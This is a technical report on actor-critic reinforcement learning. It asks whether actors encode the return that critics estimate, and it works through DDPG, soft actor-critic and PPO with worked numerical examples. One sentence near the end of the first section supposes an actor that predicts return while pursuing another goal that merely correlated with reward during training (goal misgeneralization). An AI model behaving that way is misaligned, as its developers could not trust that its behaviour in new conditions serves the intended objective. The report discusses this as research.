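# Whether actors in actor-critic reinforcement learning represent the return their critics estimate

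## What do the actor and critic learn, and what would count as representing return?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions without giving it examples of correct ones. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Actor-critic methods do this with two neural networks. The actor chooses actions, the critic estimates future reward, and the algorithm uses the critic's estimates to train the actor. Researchers have applied actor-critic methods to walking robots, video games and language models.

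The critic's estimate is easy to inspect because the critic outputs it as a number. The actor outputs only an action, or a probability for each available action. Its inner layers may still encode an estimate of future reward, or they may encode only a rule linking situations to actions. The difference matters most after training, when the critic is usually no longer used. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) notes that the critic typically serves to optimize the actor and generally plays no part in decisions. Any estimate of future reward in the finished agent must then be in the actor. An agent that uses such an estimate to choose actions could find new routes to reward when its surroundings change, whereas an agent with only a rule would keep following it.

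### Reward, return and value

At each step, the agent receives an observation of the *state* of its environment and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions or action probabilities, and in an actor-critic system the actor is the policy.

*Return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) defines it with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

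$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

If a robot will receive rewards of 0, 0 and 10 over its next three steps, its return with $\gamma = 0.9$ is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. One step later the return has risen to 9, although the robot has received no reward, because the 10 is now closer. Discounting therefore makes the return higher when the robot reaches a reward sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17.

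Policies and environments are often random, so the return can differ from run to run, and it is more useful to predict its average. The *state value* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its current policy. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose the robot has reached its charging dock, where driving forward earns 10, turning away earns 0, and either action ends the run. If the policy drives forward 80% of the time, the two action values are 10 and 0, the state value is 8, and the advantages are +2 and −8.

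An example in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why training algorithms use advantages. A drone relaying network traffic is in a state worth 4.2 by the critic's estimate. Moving to a busy area brings a return of 6.8, staying put brings 4.0, and heading for the charger brings 2.7. All three returns are positive, so an algorithm that reinforced actions in proportion to raw return would reinforce all of them. Subtracting the critic's estimate gives advantages of +2.6, −0.2 and −1.5, so only the first action becomes more likely.

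### How the two networks train

A typical training loop has four steps:

1. The actor runs in the environment while the program records each observation, action and reward.
2. The algorithm builds targets for the critic from the recorded rewards. A common target is the reward just received plus the discounted value that the critic itself assigns to the next state.
3. The algorithm adjusts the critic's weights to bring its predictions closer to those targets.
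4. The algorithm adjusts the actor's weights so that actions with better estimates become more likely.

The loop then repeats with a slightly different policy, so the true values have also changed and the critic must update its estimates.

Three algorithms recur in this report. *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), whose actor outputs a single action. Training shifts that action in the direction that raises the critic's $Q$. The version of soft actor-critic in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) has an actor that outputs a probability distribution over actions, and its training objective includes a bonus for keeping those choices random. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO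 (proximal policy optimization), which typically pairs the actor with a critic that estimates only $V$. PPO raises the probability of actions with positive estimated advantage and limits how far one round of updates can shift the policy.

The actor and critic can be separate networks, or they can share their early layers and have separate output heads. Sharing is common in language-model training, where the actor is the language model, its actions are tokens (pieces of text), and the critic is often a small value head on the same model. Some newer methods for language models have no critic. Bista explains that they instead sample several responses to one prompt and score each against the others. The actor then has no critic's estimate to learn, but there is still a return it could predict.

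### Does the actor "see" the reward?

People who discuss AI safety often say that a trained model never sees its reward. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* makes this claim. It describes training as a process in which a model acts for several episodes, a separate reward function scores the actions, and gradient descent then changes the model's parameters to make good actions more likely. On this account, reward selects among parameters, and the model never receives it, unlike a dog that is given a biscuit.

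The actor's input is normally an observation that does not include the reward. Designers can add the reward to the input, and they do so unintentionally when the observation is a video game screen that displays the score.

As a description of the actor's training, the statement obscures a difference between the algorithms. In DDPG, the reward enters only the critic's target, and the actor's update contains only the slope of the critic's output. Soft actor-critic works the same way, apart from a term for the randomness of the actor's choices. PPO's advantage estimate adds up rewards the agent collected and combines them with the critic's values. If we froze the critic and changed every recorded reward, DDPG's next actor update would stay the same, but PPO's would change.

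Neither fact settles whether an actor represents return. An image classifier also never receives the correct label as an input, but it learns to predict the label because the label is the target for its output. An ordinary actor has no such target for return, so any estimate of return inside it would form because it helps the actor choose actions or as a by-product of something else.

### Four meanings of "the actor represents return"

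In the weakest sense, an actor represents return if someone outside the network can *recover* return from its outputs. Anyone with a simulator can do this for any policy by running the actor many times from the same state and averaging the discounted sum of rewards. This works even for an actor that outputs "drive forward" whatever the observation, which contains nothing about reward. Sometimes the action probabilities alone are enough to recover the differences in $Q$ between actions. Soft actor-critic, for example, pushes these probabilities towards being proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a known constant. But adding 100 to the $Q$ of every action would leave the probabilities unchanged, so they can show which action is better, and by how much, without showing how high the expected return is.

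A stronger claim is that return is *decodable* from the actor's activations, the numbers its inner layers produce as it processes an observation. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from those activations. They run the actor, record its activations and the returns that followed, fit the probe (generally a linear one) to part of the data, and measure how well it predicts the returns in the rest.

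Probes need controls. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses probes to look for the hidden state of an environment in a policy's activations. It scores each probe by the fraction of the possible improvement over guessing that it achieves. If always guessing the most common state is right 60% of the time and the probe is right 90% of the time, the score is $(0.9 - 0.6)/(1 - 0.6) = 0.75$. A control task checks how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Another probe uses data from random play, in case the agent's own behavior keeps it in a few easily recognized states. Even with these controls, the paper takes a positive result to mean that the state is linearly recoverable from the features "and nothing more".

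That caution matters a great deal for return. Suppose a game gives one point per step for exactly 100 steps, without discounting, and the actor's observation includes a countdown clock. The return is then the number on the clock. A probe could estimate return almost perfectly from any network that passes the clock reading through its layers, very likely including one with random, untrained weights. The actor's layers would contain the return even though the actor had not computed it for any purpose.

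*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) describes a less artificial case. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one, earning more for correct decisions, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The value of a state depends on how many parts remain, but the best action depends only on whether the current part is defective. An ideal actor could therefore map every observation to one of two internal states, accept or reject, and discard the count. The ideal critic keeps a separate internal state for each possible value. An actor with access only to those states could not tell good parts from defective ones, so it could do no better than reject every part. An actor trained on this task might still encode the count, and a probe would then find it.

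An actor *uses* return only if its choice of action depends on it, and testing this takes an intervention. *When Does Reward Teach State?* edits the activations along the direction the probe identified, checks whether the preferred action changes as predicted, and compares the effect with that of an equally large edit in a random direction. The countdown clock can confound this test too. An actor that saves a risky move for the last few seconds is using the clock, but an edit to "return" will still change its behaviour because return and time left lie along the same direction in its activations. A convincing experiment needs situations in which return varies while the clock, or anything else that stands in for return, does not.

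The strongest claim is that the actor *pursues* return as a goal, choosing actions because they lead to more of it. Showing that an actor uses an estimate of return does not establish this. A walking robot's actor might contain an estimate that drops sharply just before a fall, and the drop might trigger a bracing movement. The estimate would then affect behaviour without the actor ever comparing actions by the return they would bring. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. This rules out pursuit, but is compatible with actors in which return is decodable and actors that use it. An actor could even predict return accurately throughout training while competently pursuing something else that happened to go along with reward. The difference would show only in new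 conditions (goal misgeneralization).

### Which return?

"Return" could mean any of three quantities that an actor might represent: the critic's estimate, the current policy's true expected return from a state, or the best return any policy could achieve from that state. For the robot at its dock, with its 80% chance of driving forward, the true value is 8, the best achievable value is 10, and an imperfect critic might output 7.

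Critics are imperfect. Lillicrap and colleagues compared the trained DDPG critic's estimates with the returns on test episodes. The estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, though the actor still learned good policies there. Haarnoja and colleagues train two critics and take the lower estimate, to counter a known tendency to overestimate. Their critics' values also include the bonus for future randomness, so an actor that copied them perfectly would represent reward plus that bonus rather than return alone.

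In an easy task, late in training, all three numbers can be nearly equal, so a probe that decodes one also decodes the others. They differ early in training, when the policy is still far from the best one, and in states where the critic is wrong. The critic's mistakes are especially informative, because if the number in the actor reproduces them, it probably came from the critic, whereas if it tracks the true return, the actor more likely worked it out from its observations. This evidence is not conclusive, since two networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake independently.

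### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the actor internalizes the value function. Good choices depend on consequences, and a network that predicts how well things will turn out can handle situations that no fixed rule covers. Training favours whatever internal procedure gets more reward, and that procedure may well be to predict outcomes and compare them, even when the training algorithm does no planning. The actor's updates also derive from value estimates throughout training, so value-related structure could enter its weights that way.

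On the rival hypothesis, the actor learns little more than a mapping from situations to the actions that the critic's estimates favoured. The update depends on the actor's output, so any internal computation that produces the right output is sufficient. On the assembly line, the right output requires one bit of information. Garcin and colleagues also show that extra information about value can be harmful, because when values differ between training levels, it can lead a network to recognize individual levels and overfit to them. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a similar account. In its example, reward for picking up trash strengthens subroutines for recognizing and seeking trash, without requiring an estimate of how much reward the trash will bring.

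Value information in an actor is not by itself evidence for internalization. Garcin and colleagues distinguish two ways a critic could lead to this information being there without sharing any layers with the actor. The critic's influence on training might lead the agent into situations whose observations reveal more about value, or the updates might make the actor better at extracting value from the same observations. Only the second is internalization in any interesting sense. Telling them apart requires comparing the value information in the actor's layers with what is already available in its input.

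An actor might also fall between the hypotheses, ranking the available actions in each state, and even encoding the gaps in value between them, without any estimate of the state's overall value. At the charging dock, such an actor would encode that driving forward is better than turning away by 10, but nothing in its layers would correspond to the state's overall value of 8.

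## What does the critic tell the actor in DDPG and soft actor-critic?

DDPG and soft actor-critic both train the actor on the slope of the critic's output, $Q(s,a)$, with respect to the action. This slope shows which way to adjust the action, but it can be the same in a state with a value of 8 as in a state with a value of 800. When the two networks share no weights, the actor's updates therefore carry information about differences in value between actions but not about the state's overall value, as in the charging-dock example.

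### The deterministic policy gradient

Both algorithms suit continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. With three possible actions, a program can compare the critic's output for each and choose the action with the highest. With a continuous action, it would have to search the whole range at every step, which Lillicrap and colleagues considered too slow to be practical with large networks. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014) instead adjust the actor so that its output moves in the direction that raises $Q$. Researchers had previously believed that the policy gradient did not exist for a deterministic policy, or that computing it required a model of the environment.

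Write $\mu_\theta(s)$ for the action that an actor with weights $\theta$ outputs in state $s$. The value of the state is the critic's quantity $Q$ at that action, $V(s) = Q(s, \mu_\theta(s))$. A small change to the weights alters this value in two ways, because it changes the action in $s$ and also the actions in every later state $s'$:

$$\nabla_\theta V(s) = \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta V(s')\right]$$

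The first term is the chain rule: how far the weights move the action, times how far the action moves $Q$. The second term is the same gradient one step later, so we can expand it in the same way, and keep going. Averaging over starting states gives the deterministic policy gradient theorem, where $J$ is the expected return from the start and $\rho$ weights each state by how often and how soon the actor visits it:

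$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right]$$

Changing the actor also changes which states it visits, but the formula doesn't need a separate term for this because $Q$ already includes an action's effect on later states.

DDPG applies the formula to batches of recorded experience. For each recorded state, it computes the action that the current actor would take, feeds that action to the critic, and traces the critic's output back through the action to the actor's weights. This step doesn't use the recorded action. If an actor has a single weight and outputs $a = \theta x$, the observation is $x = 2$, and the critic's slope with respect to the action is 3, then the gradient for $\theta$ is $3 \times 2 = 6$. The formula is approximate here because the recorded states come from older versions of the actor and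 the critic is itself an estimate. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) shows that an actor's objective under a learned critic differs from the true expected return by the critic's one-step prediction error, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits.

The actor follows the slope of the critic's estimate even when its actions have no effect on the true return. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) gives an extreme case. In a generative adversarial network, one network generates images and another estimates whether an image is real. The generator has no access to real images and improves by following the slope of the other network's output as the pixels change. The paper recasts this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the environment randomly shows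 either the generated image or a real one, and the reward is 1 if the image is real. The generator cannot affect the reward, so the true policy gradient is always zero. The generator can still learn to produce realistic images, given a few changes to the standard actor-critic setup. Elaborate behaviour in an actor is therefore not evidence that it has learned anything about return.

### The level of Q and the stakes

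A simple critic shows what does and does not get through. Suppose a car's steering is a single number $a$ and the critic's output in each state is a downward-curving parabola:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s) - k(s)\,(a - a^*(s))^2$$

Here $a^*(s)$ is the best action and $c(s)$, the *level*, is the value of taking it. The *stakes* $k(s)$ determine how much a steering error lowers the value. The slope of the value with respect to the action is $2k(s)(a^*(s) - a)$, which does not contain $c(s)$.

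For example, an actor might currently output 0 in two states where the best action is 0.5. One is a wide road near the destination, where the expected return is high and the action has little effect on it. The other is a narrow bridge far from the destination, where the expected return is lower and the action affects it more.

| | Wide road | Narrow bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Level $c$ | 100 | 0 |
| Stakes $k$ | 1 | 10 |
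| $Q$ at the actor's action, 0 | 99.75 | −2.5 |
| Slope at 0 | 1 | 10 |
| $Q$ at the best action, 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Slope at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The actor's update is ten times as large on the bridge as on the road, although the bridge is worth about 100 less. Raising the road's level from 100 to 1,000 would not change its slope of 1. Once the actor outputs 0.5, both slopes are zero, so the training signal is the same in both states.

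Silver and colleagues proved a more general version of this. They found conditions under which a learned critic can replace the true $Q$ without changing the actor's expected gradient, and these conditions concern only the critic's slopes at the actor's own actions. A critic that meets them can therefore add any differentiable function of the state to its output. An estimate of the state's value is the natural choice, but an arbitrary function would give the actor the same gradient. In one of their experiments, a simulated octopus arm with 20 action dimensions learned to strike a target, using a critic with a separate network for the state's value. That network helped to train the rest of the critic but added nothing to the slope that the actor followed.

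The critic's level in a state can still affect the actor indirectly, through earlier states, because $Q(s,a)$ includes the value of the next state. If steering slightly further left leads to a state worth 101 instead of one worth 100, the slope in the current state reflects that difference. The actor's behaviour on the approach to a junction can therefore depend on the levels of the roads beyond it. A critic that overestimated every state by 50 would give the same updates as an accurate one, because only differences affect the slope. An error in the level of a single state could change how the actor behaves on the way there, but not the actor's update in the state itself.

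The actor does receive the direction of the best action and, during training, the stakes. Suppose each update moves the action by 0.01 times the slope. The remaining error then shrinks by 2% per update on the road and by 20% on the bridge, so halving it takes about 34 updates on the road and about 3 on the bridge. *Quasi-Newton Compatible Actor-Critic for Deterministic Policies* (2025) notes that updates that only follow the gradient often converge slowly when gradient sizes vary. If we stopped training early, the actor would therefore be more accurate where errors matter more. With enough training and capacity, it would reach the best action in both places, and its output would no longer show which one had the higher stakes.

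An actor with too little capacity has to compromise, and the stakes decide where it fits best. Say the best action on the bridge is −0.5 instead, and the actor cannot distinguish the two states, so it must output one action for both. If it visits them equally often, the action with the highest average $Q$ is the average of 0.5 and −0.5, weighted by the stakes:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 10 \times (-0.5)}{11} \approx -0.41$$

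This is close to the best action for the bridge. If the actor visited the road ten times as often, the weights would be equal and the compromise would be 0. The levels make no difference in either case. Real actors are rarely this limited, though actor size does affect performance.

An actor could appear to represent value because its features track the stakes. A robot close to falling is often in a state with high stakes and a low level, so features that help the actor to be precise in such states would also predict return. A probe could then decode return from an actor whose training signal never contained the level. The actor might also compute an estimate of return from its observations for some other use. The formula rules out only the update in the state itself as a source of such an estimate.

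### The soft actor-critic loss

Soft actor-critic has to set the spread of the actor's actions as well as their centre. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gives the actor's distribution $\pi(a|s)$ a target proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where the *temperature* $\alpha$ controls how much randomness is worth relative to reward. Dividing this exponential by the normalizer $Z(s) = \int \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)\,da$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

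The loss measures how far the actor is from this target by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(a|s) - \log \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{Z(s)}\right]$$

Multiplying by $\alpha$ and splitting up the logarithm gives

$$\alpha D = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\alpha \log \pi(a|s) - Q(s,a)\right] + \alpha \log Z(s)$$

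The normalizer depends on the critic and the state but not on the actor's weights, so its gradient with respect to those weights is zero. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore leave the normalizer out and train the actor on the expectation alone.

The omitted term determines the state's value. Soft actor-critic defines the value of a state as the average of $Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s)$, which is the expected return plus the bonus for randomness. When the actor matches its target, $\log \pi(a|s)$ equals $Q(s,a)/\alpha - \log Z(s)$, and substituting this gives $V(s) = \alpha \log Z(s)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $V(s)$ is 99.95 on the wide road and −0.28 on the bridge, almost the same as the levels.

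The expectation that remains in the loss is exactly $-V(s)$ for the current actor, so the loss for a single state is that state's estimated value with the sign reversed. But the actor's weights change according to the gradient of the loss, which does not depend on the value's overall level. DDPG also uses only the gradient of the quantity it maximizes, $Q(s, \mu_\theta(s))$.

In the driving example we can work out the ideal actor. Suppose it outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and ignore for now the function that squashes actions into an allowed range. The loss in one state is then

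$$-c + k(m - a^*)^2 + k\sigma^2 - \alpha \log \sigma + \text{constant}$$

The level is an added constant, so it affects neither $m$ nor $\sigma$. The best mean is $a^*$. The term $k\sigma^2$ penalizes wide distributions and $-\alpha \log \sigma$ penalizes narrow ones, and the two balance at $\sigma^2 = \alpha/(2k)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the standard deviation is 0.32 on the road and 0.10 on the bridge.

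A fully trained soft actor-critic actor's output still shows how much the choice of action matters, unlike a fully trained DDPG actor's. This is because DDPG evaluates the critic's slope at one action per state, while soft actor-critic evaluates it at actions sampled from the actor's distribution. On the bridge, the slope is +2 at an action of 0.4 and −2 at 0.6. Both slopes push the actor towards a narrower spread, while the randomness bonus pushes it towards a wider one. The resulting spread depends on how sharply $Q$ curves around the best action, so an observer can recover some differences in value between actions from the actor's log-probabilities.

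In Haarnoja and colleagues' later version of the algorithm, the actor's behaviour reflects even the stakes only on a relative scale, because the algorithm adjusts the temperature automatically to keep the average randomness of the actions at a chosen target. Randomness can still vary from state to state. If we doubled every reward in the driving example, all the stakes would double, the algorithm would settle on a temperature twice as high, and the standard deviations would return to 0.32 and 0.10. With a fixed temperature, the scale of the rewards does affect the actor's behaviour. In the original *Soft Actor-Critic* experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, the actor chose actions nearly uniformly when rewards were small and nearly deterministically when they were large.

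The spread often has no effect on what the trained agent does. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated their agents by taking the mean action, which generally gave higher returns than sampling. The actor still computes a standard deviation that reflects how much the choice of action matters.

The level of the critics' estimates has a small role in soft actor-critic because the actor's update uses the lower of the two. If one critic outputs 100 and the other 99, the actor follows the slope of the second. The relative levels therefore determine which slope the actor follows, but adding the same amount to both estimates changes nothing. All of this assumes that the actor and critics are separate networks, as in the standard setup that *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro, 2025) describes. If the networks share layers, the critic's training can put information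 about the level into those layers.

### Accurate returns or accurate slopes?

The critic in these algorithms is trained to predict returns, but the actor needs the slope of those predictions with respect to the action. In *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) argue that accurate predictions of return are, on their own, "useless for policy optimization" with a deterministic actor. For example, a critic could output the correct value of each state and ignore the action. Its predictions for the actor's own actions would be perfect, but its slope would be zero everywhere, so the actor would never improve. A critic whose predictions were all too high by exactly 100 would train the actor as well as a correct critic, because a constant error doesn't change the slope.

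Silver and colleagues had expected a reasonably accurate and smooth critic to have approximately correct slopes. Accuracy alone does not guarantee this. Adding $0.01 \sin(1000a)$ to the critic changes its predictions by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10, which is ten times the slope of 1 on the wide road.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski proved a bound that makes the point precise. Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the true $Q$ minus the critic's estimate. The error in the actor's gradient satisfies

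$$\left\|\nabla_\theta J - \widehat{\nabla}_\theta J\right\| \le \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left\|\nabla_a \delta(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right\|$$

where $L$ limits how strongly the actor's output responds to its weights. The right-hand side contains the slope of the critic's error and not its size. This is an upper limit, so accurate slopes are enough for an accurate gradient, but inaccurate ones need not be disastrous.

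D'Oro and Jaśkowski then measured the slopes of an ordinary critic on a simple task, swinging up a pendulum. They froze a randomly initialized actor, trained only the critic, and compared its slopes with the true ones, which they computed by differentiating through the simulator. The critic failed completely to predict the true slopes. Yet agents with ordinary critics do learn reasonable policies, which surprised them. One possible explanation is that a slope can have the wrong size and still point the right way. Multiplying the slope on the bridge by any positive number would leave the best action at 0.5. If so, an ordinary actor may receive distorted information about the stakes, and none about the level. The experiment covers only four runs on one task with an untrained actor, so it does not show how large the distortion is in a successful agent.

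Their algorithm, MAGE, trains the critic's slopes directly. An action affects future rewards by changing the next state, so MAGE first learns a model of the environment and differentiates through it. It then penalizes errors in the critic's slopes and, less heavily, errors in its value estimates. Without the penalty on value errors, the critic's slopes on the pendulum task quickly shrank to near zero in every state. This happened even when D'Oro and Jaśkowski used the true dynamics in place of a learned model, and they did not find the cause.

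On simulated control tasks, MAGE learned at least as fast as the algorithms it was compared with over the first 100,000 steps. On HalfCheetah, a running task, its best average return over three million steps was 9,661, against 8,373 for an otherwise identical algorithm with an ordinary critic. Returns varied a lot across the five runs, with a spread of 2,821 for MAGE and 1,860 for the alternative, so the early learning speed is better evidence than this difference in return. MAGE also took about twice as long to train.

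Most later papers accept the diagnosis and propose other remedies. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments*, report that MAGE performs poorly in random or noisy environments, because the slopes it is trained to predict are then random too. Their critic predicts a distribution of returns and slopes, and they extend MAGE's bound to cover such critics. They also prove that repeated updates of the critic converge if the environment and policy respond smoothly enough to small changes. If they don't, the remedy is to discount future rewards more heavily.

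Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, estimate the slope from the critic's values at two points in the action space instead of differentiating the critic. On the wide road, $Q$ is 99.84 at 0.1 and 99.64 at −0.1, and dividing the difference of 0.2 by the distance of 0.2 gives the correct slope of 1. The subtraction cancels the level of $Q$. Small ripples in the critic also matter less, because the estimate spans a wider interval.

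Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, address rewards that jump suddenly. In their test problem, the agent earns 1 if its action is within a narrow band around 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the true slope is zero almost everywhere. The DDPG critic they trained on it had noisy slopes. Their method defines a smoothed $Q$ in which future actions vary randomly, and estimates the actor's gradient by averaging $Q(s, a + \sigma w)\,w/\sigma$ over random perturbations $w$. It performed better than DDPG on most of the discretized-reward versions of standard tasks.

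The level of $Q$ cancels out of this average but still affects each sample. On the wide road with $\sigma = 0.1$, a perturbation of $w = 1$ contributes about +998 and $w = -1$ about −996. They average to the correct slope of 1, but an actor trained on a few samples would receive mostly noise. Subtracting 100 from $Q$ beforehand would change the two contributions to −1.6 and +3.6, with the same average.

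## What does the critic tell the actor in PPO?

PPO's critic estimates only $V(s)$, the overall value of a state. Unlike DDPG and soft actor-critic, PPO uses this quantity in the actor's updates, mainly by subtracting the estimate from the return that the agent collected. This subtraction has no effect on the actor's average update. The actor mostly learns how actions in the same state compare with each other.

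### The clipped objective

In each round of training, PPO computes an advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ for each recorded action and then makes several passes over the data, adjusting the actor as it goes. Let $w_t(\theta)$ be the probability that the current actor gives to a recorded action, divided by the probability at the start of the round:

$$w_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

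A simple objective would be the average of $w_t \hat{A}_t$, which increases as good actions become more likely and bad ones less likely. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated passes with this objective often changed the policy destructively. Their clipped objective is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(w_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

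The clip function moves any ratio outside the allowed range to the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 and an estimated advantage of +2. The objective increases until the probability reaches 0.6 and is flat after that, so the sample stops affecting the actor. If the advantage were −2, the sample would lower the probability to 0.4 and then stop having an effect. The minimum matters when the actor has moved the wrong way. If the probability of the action with the +2 advantage has fallen to 0.3, the unclipped term is lower, and its gradient raises the probability again. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82 and the unclipped one −0.39.

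The critic affects this objective only through $\hat{A}_t$. At the start of a round every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing and the gradient is the average of $\hat{A}_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$. Later in the round, clipping reduces the effect of differences in advantage size, because a sample with an advantage of 200 stops contributing to the gradient at the same ratio as one with an advantage of 2. Other samples can still move the probability further because they affect the same weights.

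### Generalized advantage estimation

The critic has no output for individual actions, so PPO has to estimate advantages from what happened after each action. The quickest way is to look one step ahead:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ is the reward plus the critic's discounted value for the next state, minus its value for the state the agent left. If the critic is accurate, $\delta_t$ equals the advantage on average. The slowest way to estimate the advantage is to wait until the run ends and subtract $V(s_t)$ from the return. That estimate doesn't depend on the critic's values for later states, but it includes the randomness of every later step.

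Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine the two. They take the estimates that look 1, 2, 3 and more steps ahead, and average them with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

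With $\lambda = 0$ this is the one-step estimate, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the full return minus $V(s_t)$.

The robot that receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10 shows the difference. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns from its three states are 8.1, 9 and 10. Suppose the robot always gets these rewards, and the critic values the first and third states correctly but gives the second a value of 5. The three one-step estimates are then −3.6, 4 and 0, even though the true advantage of the first action is zero.

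| $\lambda$ | Calculation | Estimated advantage of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| 0.95 | −3.6 + 0.855 × 4 | −0.18 |
| 1 | −3.6 + 0.9 × 4 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the critic's mistake makes a perfectly good action look bad. With $\lambda = 1$, the mistake cancels completely. Collecting the terms of the formula shows why:

$$\hat{A}_t = -V(s_t) + \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \left[ r_{t+l} + \gamma(1-\lambda)V(s_{t+l+1}) \right]$$

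The critic's values for later states are all multiplied by $1-\lambda$, so they disappear when $\lambda = 1$. Only the baseline $-V(s_t)$ remains, so the actor's expected update depends on the sampled returns and not on the critic's estimates. When $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in the values of later states bias the actor's update.

The bias can be large even with $\lambda$ close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the values that Schulman and colleagues used for PPO, an error of 10 in the critic's estimate for the next state alone changes the estimated advantage by about 0.5. If an action leads to a long stretch of states that the critic overrates by 10, the change is about 8.3. A critic that overrates every state by the same amount makes actions that end the run look worse than they are, because the program sets the remaining value to zero when a run ends. In a task that never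 ended, this error would be harmless, as in DDPG.

Even with $\lambda = 1$, the critic is purely a baseline only if the program records complete runs. PPO often stops recording partway through a run and uses the critic's value for the last state in place of the later rewards. On Atari games, Schulman and colleagues recorded 128 steps at a time. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 1$, the last state's value has a weight of 0.28 in the first step's estimate and 0.90 in the estimate ten steps before the end.

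Intermediate values of $\lambda$ work best in practice. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues got their best results on a pole-balancing task with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99, and found that $\lambda = 0$ gave too much bias and poor performance. A PPO actor therefore usually receives some information from the critic about later states. As in DDPG, this information is about where an action leads. The value of the current state is used only as the baseline.

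### Why a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged

Let $b(s)$ be any quantity that doesn't depend on the sampled action. Its average contribution to the actor's gradient in state $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[b(s)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\right] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)}$$

$$= b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

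The actor's action probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others. An equal push on every action therefore cancels out, leaving no net change to any of the actor's weights, including those in its hidden layers.

At the charging dock, driving forward gives a return of 10 and turning away gives 0. Suppose the actor has one weight $\theta$ and drives forward with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, currently 0.8. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.2 for driving forward and −0.8 for turning away. The update for each sample is the gradient for the action taken, multiplied by the difference between the return and the baseline. A positive update makes driving forward more likely.

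| Baseline | Update after driving forward (80% of samples) | Update after turning away (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 (the correct value) | 0.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | −198 | 800 | 1.6 |

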